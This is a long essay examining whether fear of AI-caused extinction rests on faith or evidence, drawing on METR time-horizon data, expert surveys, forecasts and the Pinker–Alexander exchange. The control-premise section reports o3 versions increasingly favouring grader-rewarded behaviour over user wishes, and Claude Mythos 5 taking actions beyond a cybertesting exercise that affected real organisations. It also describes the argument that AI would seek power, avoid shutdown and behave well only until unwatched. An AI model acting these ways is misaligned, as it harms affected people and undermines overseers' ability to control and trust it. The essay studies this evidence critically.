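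This is also part of why Brennan doesn't call the whole community a cult. They describe it as "remarkably functional" and note that Yudkowsky has avoided running it, discourages his readers from cutting themselves off, and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. Brennan is an insider who interviewed acquaintances, so this account may be too generous. Brennan also has no figures for how often comparable communities produce such groups, and one interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only dysfunctional in more interesting ways. But Brennan does challenge the community's favourite ideas, advising readers to trust an argument less the longer and more abstract it gets, particularly if it concludes that nothing else matters. Cegłowski gave his audience in Zagreb similar advice.

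### The argument from failed predictions

In *The AI messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Briggs (2022) imagines a man who says that God is coming, perhaps in 20 years or perhaps in 200. If we are ready, the man says, we will have heaven on earth and our descendants may spread across the galaxy, but if we aren't, we will all die. Briggs thinks that most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety have the same form. Every past claim of this form has been wrong, so he gives the new one almost no weight. An essay for the Social Science Research Council goes further, arguing that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

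A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the probability of an event from a record like this. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and we began by treating every possible chance of it as equally likely, the probability that it happens next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose people have predicted the end of the world 200 times and have always been wrong. The probability that the next prediction is right is then 1/202, or about 0.5%. Even this isn't negligible, because with eight billion people alive, a 0.5% chance of extinction means 40 million expected deaths.

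The figure also depends heavily on which predictions we count, and Laplace's rule gives no way to choose them. One reader replied to Briggs that Christianity is by far the biggest story of this kind and has probably inspired many of the others. If the 200 predictions are variations on 20 independent ones, the rule gives 1/22, or about 4.5%. The same reader listed warnings that would have sounded just as wild but were right: a physicist in 1942 describing atomic weapons, a doctor in January 2020 describing a pandemic, and a scout in 1519 telling the Aztecs about strangers in giant boats. Adding ten such successes to the 200 failures gives 11/212, or about 5%. Someone who counts only warnings about a technology that people were already building might find eight, all mistaken, and get 1/10.

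Briggs answered that he meant a godlike creature that brings heaven to those who prepare and death to those who don't, not just any great change. Another reader thought that at least the part about death described the arrival of European armies surprisingly well. And the man in Briggs's story knows what his god wants, whereas people who fear AI do so because they don't know what goals it will have.

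It can even be hard to say whether a prediction failed. After the First World War, according to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), nearly every Western thinker worried that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Civilisation survived, so the prediction counts as a failure. But the next war killed far more people and ended with the atomic bomb, which made the worry much more reasonable.

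A further problem with judging extinction predictions by their record is that nobody would be left to write down one that came true. Survivors will see only failed predictions, so they can't tell from the record whether the danger was tiny or they were extremely lucky. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a student of philosophy and religion, makes this point, though it sides with Briggs. The record does show that reading dates out of scripture is a bad method, but it provides little evidence about other methods.

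The student proposes a better test, based on whether the people making a frightening prediction have been right about anything that people would be alive to check. Climate scientists pass, since a review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000 found that all of them correctly projected warming and ten got the amount about right. AI researchers fail, in the student's view, because they have promised too much since the 1950s, and Japan spent $850 million on a project that ended "with a whimper" in 1992. This complaint is fair about the field's first decades, but it is much weaker now that AI is solving mathematical problems that people had struggled with for decades.

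One defender of AI safety work accepted most of Briggs's reasoning. He agreed that arguments of this kind are usually wrong, and said he was justified in believing this one only if his community reasons better than most groups that expect the end of the world. He thought it did, but was very worried that it might stop. Another reader described how that could happen. The early converts had weighed the evidence, but as the cause grew, people would join because of their friends, the money or the recruiters.

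The charge returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how his post dominated the headlines. Within three days, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) had grouped Coxon with Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass starvation in 1970, and Jimmy Carter, who warned in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil reserves within about a decade. The grouping is very broad, since neither Ehrlich nor Carter was predicting extinction.

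In an essay published the following week, Duncan accepts that Coxon may well be sincere. The essay's more practical complaint is that the people who assess the danger belong to the same small social circle as the people whose work they assess. Duncan wants them to declare their conflicts of interest and outsiders to repeat their experiments.

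## Whether the concern about AI rests on faith

Duncan's wish for repeated experiments makes sense only if experiments can provide evidence about the danger, and for some parts of it they can. The fear that AI will wipe out humanity depends on two premises. The capability premise is that AI will soon match or exceed people at most intellectual work. The control premise is that AI this capable could escape human control and kill everyone. Metz treated both as matters of faith, but each needs its own evidence, because a machine could outdo every living scientist and still be perfectly obedient.

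### How capable AI is becoming

To show Metz that forecasts of powerful AI had some basis, Davis cited METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months. METR calls this length the 50% time horizon and introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled programmers to do a task and averages the times of those who succeed, then has an AI attempt the same task several times. After repeating this for many tasks, it fits the curve *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *p* is the chance that the AI succeeds, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*, the task length at which *p* is one half.

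GPT-5, which OpenAI released just after Metz's article, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this figure measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI can work, and AI usually finishes much faster than a person. GPT-5 would fail half the time at this horizon, so the figure doesn't mean that anyone could leave it alone with two hours of work. For an 80% success rate, the horizon was 25 minutes.

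In the interview, Metz called trends like this "logarithmic", but growth with a fixed doubling time is exponential, whereas logarithmic growth keeps slowing down. After *m* months the horizon is 2^(*m*/7) times its starting length. The mix-up is easy to make because METR's graph often has a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so exponential growth looks like a straight line.

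At the seven-month doubling time Davis cited, the horizon would have grown about 4.9-fold in the sixteen months since the article, from GPT-5's figure to roughly 11 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now around 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that is more than 17 times GPT-5's horizon. Metz was right that trend lines can't be relied on to continue, but in this case growth sped up.

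The exact figures are uncertain. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest, and its longer new tasks also depend on estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that plausible errors in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time barely changed. The statistician William Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

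A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work, since they are self-contained and a computer can usually check the answer. Metz had a good example of the difference in another METR study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large software projects. They brought 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

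That result should worry anyone who judges AI by how useful it feels. But it was about early 2025 tools used by people who already knew their projects extremely well. In a follow-up METR published in February 2026, programmers from the original group took about 18% less time with AI, though the uncertainty ranged from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many programmers now avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI.

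The Remote Labor Index is a better test of ordinary paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. It uses real freelance projects and measures how often an AI's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best AI at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Fable 5.2 still fell short on most of the projects, but the top score had risen greatly in 13 months.

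Models did worse in other tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Companies train AI largely by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which is much harder to do for a skill like choosing a research direction.

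The writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap undermines the forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's graph with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. If the gap is growing, as Naam argues, it matters much more, because adding a year or two to the forecast wouldn't correct it.

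There is also evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR studied this at Anthropic and found, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

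The capability premise could turn out to be wrong. Evidence against it would be time horizons that stop growing for a couple of years, or models that keep improving on checkable problems without getting better at anything else. The post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies have been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on trial-and-error training and can't keep doing that once the share is large. Progress hadn't slowed by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

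Nobody has to accept the capability premise on faith, because people are measuring AI's abilities. The premise may be wrong about judgement, perhaps the ability that matters most, but people are measuring that too.

### Whether such AI could escape control

The control premise is harder to test. In *The Problem*, by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), MIRI sets out the argument in four steps. First, AI won't stop at the human level, just as it didn't in Go, where within about a year it went from never beating a professional to never losing to one. Second, a superintelligence would pursue goals, because a machine that can carry out long and difficult projects has to keep steering towards a result. Third, the goals would probably be the wrong ones, because training rewards an AI's behaviour and doesn't let engineers choose its goals. Fourth, a superintelligence with the wrong goals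 would be lethal, because gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help it achieve nearly any goal, and people would be in the way.

Current experiments bear mostly on the third step. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI asked whether training teaches an AI to do what people want or whatever earns a high score from the grader, the program that scores its answers. The two usually look the same, so the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader rewarded.

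More training made the model act more as if it cared about the score. MIRI's argument predicts this result, which may not have been inevitable. But pursuing a high score is very far from trying to kill anyone, and the run didn't include the safety training that companies add before releasing a model.

In a less artificial case, the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left the model's internet access on. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking that it applies to its public models, so the rate doesn't describe what ordinary users would see. The incident does show that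 a capable model can go beyond the limits of a task when nothing physically stops it.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through bad goals as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of their training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

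This is reassuring about July 2026 but rather worrying about later years, because if the models are safe because they are weak, every advance that supports the capability premise makes them less safe. METR published a separate judgment two weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

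Neither Højmark's experiment nor METR's review can show that AI will cause human extinction, or how likely that is. A disobedient AI would still need a way to kill eight billion people and overcome everyone trying to stop it, who may have other AIs helping them. Engineers may also learn to correct the faults they are now finding, and METR's verdict does not cover future models. Predicting extinction from this evidence requires arguments about much more capable machines, and Metz was right to say that nobody can demonstrate that part.

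If the concern rests on evidence, good news must also be able to weaken it. If AI became much more capable while misbehaviour became rarer in tests that had reliably caught models with deliberately planted bad goals, people should be less afraid. Some might reply that a sufficiently clever AI would behave well until it no longer had to. That could be true, and it is a sensible reason to distrust easy tests. But if someone counts bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof of deception, no result could change their mind, and "faith" would be a fair word for their belief.

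### Concern outside the community

If people feared AI only after joining the rationalists, we should suspect that the community was producing the belief. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Davis had brought up with Metz, is the obvious counterexample, though his estimates vary a lot. Bensinger and colleagues quote him suggesting a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and saying in April 2024 that he thought the risk was over 50%. In September 2026 he told the BBC that another researcher's estimate of more than 10% within a decade was "not unreasonable". These are impressions from someone who knows the technology well, and we shouldn't treat them as measurements.

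Surveys reach people who are less famous and less likely to know any rationalists. Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and got 111 responses. About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about.

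One person in ten responded, so those who cared about the subject may well have been overrepresented. Field also found that the least worried experts knew least about the arguments. In the sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal will pursue things like resources and self-preservation. Field takes this as a reason to explain the arguments better. But it could equally be that people who are already worried seek out the arguments, just as believers tend to know more theology than atheists.

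*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) reports a larger survey that avoids some of these problems. Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The survey dates from 2024, so the respondents weren't reacting to this year's headlines. An answer this common is very hard to explain by membership of a community in Berkeley.

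It doesn't follow that the researchers are right. The science writer Philip Ball objects that the press treats people who build AI as the best judges of whether it will kill us. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complains that hardly anyone asked where Coxon's claims came from, and argues that the industry has encouraged a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand.

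Ball is right about expertise. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't tell you how hard it is to make a biological weapon, or how governments would respond to an AI that had escaped. But the same objection applies to builders who say everything will be fine. The argument is less convincing as an explanation of where the fear came from, since Ball's examples include Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, who weren't selling AI. Alexander adds that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. A survey of builders can show that the fear isn't limited to one subculture, but judging whether it is justified requires examining the arguments.

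### Forecasts that have failed

People who hold a belief on faith don't usually say what would prove them wrong within a year or so. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, did almost exactly that in April 2025 with "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, which Alexander co-wrote. In one of its two endings, an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills nearly everyone.

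Readers could check the scenario because it contained numbers. In August 2025, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong page, noticed that AI was behind the scenario's schedule. The scenario forecast a score of 85% on a well-known programming test by the end of that month, but the best model had about 75%. That same month, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen good arguments for time horizons reaching eight hours by then, which hadn't happened. Greenblatt and the commenters could have explained these results away, but they reported them on the rationalists' own website.

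The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts too. In December 2025 it published a new model that put full automation of programming several years later than the old one had. Then progress sped up. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Until then, the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Religious groups that predict the end of the world also change their dates, but they generally do so after the date has passed, and rarely because new evidence points to a later one.

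Forecasters have sometimes underestimated how fast AI would improve. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance of its being below 40 hours. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecast much too conservative. She works at METR, so she had better information than most people.

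But these are all forecasts about capability. Estimates of the odds of extinction have no comparable record, and people rarely say which result would lower their estimate from 30% to 10%. Someone can revise the date they expect superintelligence to arrive without ever seriously reconsidering what it would do.

### Pinker's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the arguments for AI risk, which makes him a more useful sceptic than most people who compare the fear to a religion. The summary of Pinker (2026), *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls the dangers of AI real but suggests that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Alexander answered in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker replied at length in November.

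Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with the biological attack from "AI 2027" and points out that 2027, the year its authors had considered most likely, was six weeks away. The joke is good but slightly unfair, because the authors meant the year extremely capable AI would arrive, and the attack comes three years later in the scenario.

Pinker has a stronger point about the odds. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). A weather forecaster who says 30% can learn from thousands of earlier forecasts, but nobody has such a record for human extinction. Davis's defence of probabilities therefore works much better for time horizons than for the end of the world. Still, Pinker can't avoid the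 problem by leaving out the number, because anyone who decides how much to spend on preventing a disaster is guessing how likely it is, and a low guess has to be justified as much as a high one.

Pinker also doubts that a more intelligent machine would want power. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* he argued that intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a goal, and that being intelligent doesn't give anyone a particular goal. People who fear AI mostly agree, but they argue that an AI with almost any goal would find power useful, whether or not it enjoyed having it. Pinker could reply that engineers can build machines with narrow tasks and firm limits, as they do with other technology. The Mythos 5 incident suggests that this is harder than it sounds, but doesn't show that it's impossible.

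In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to identify the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about extinction risk in interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what would happen and what would cause it, less about values, and seldom about present facts. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the danger is overblown, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling a superintelligence is impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people would get a second chance after a serious mistake.
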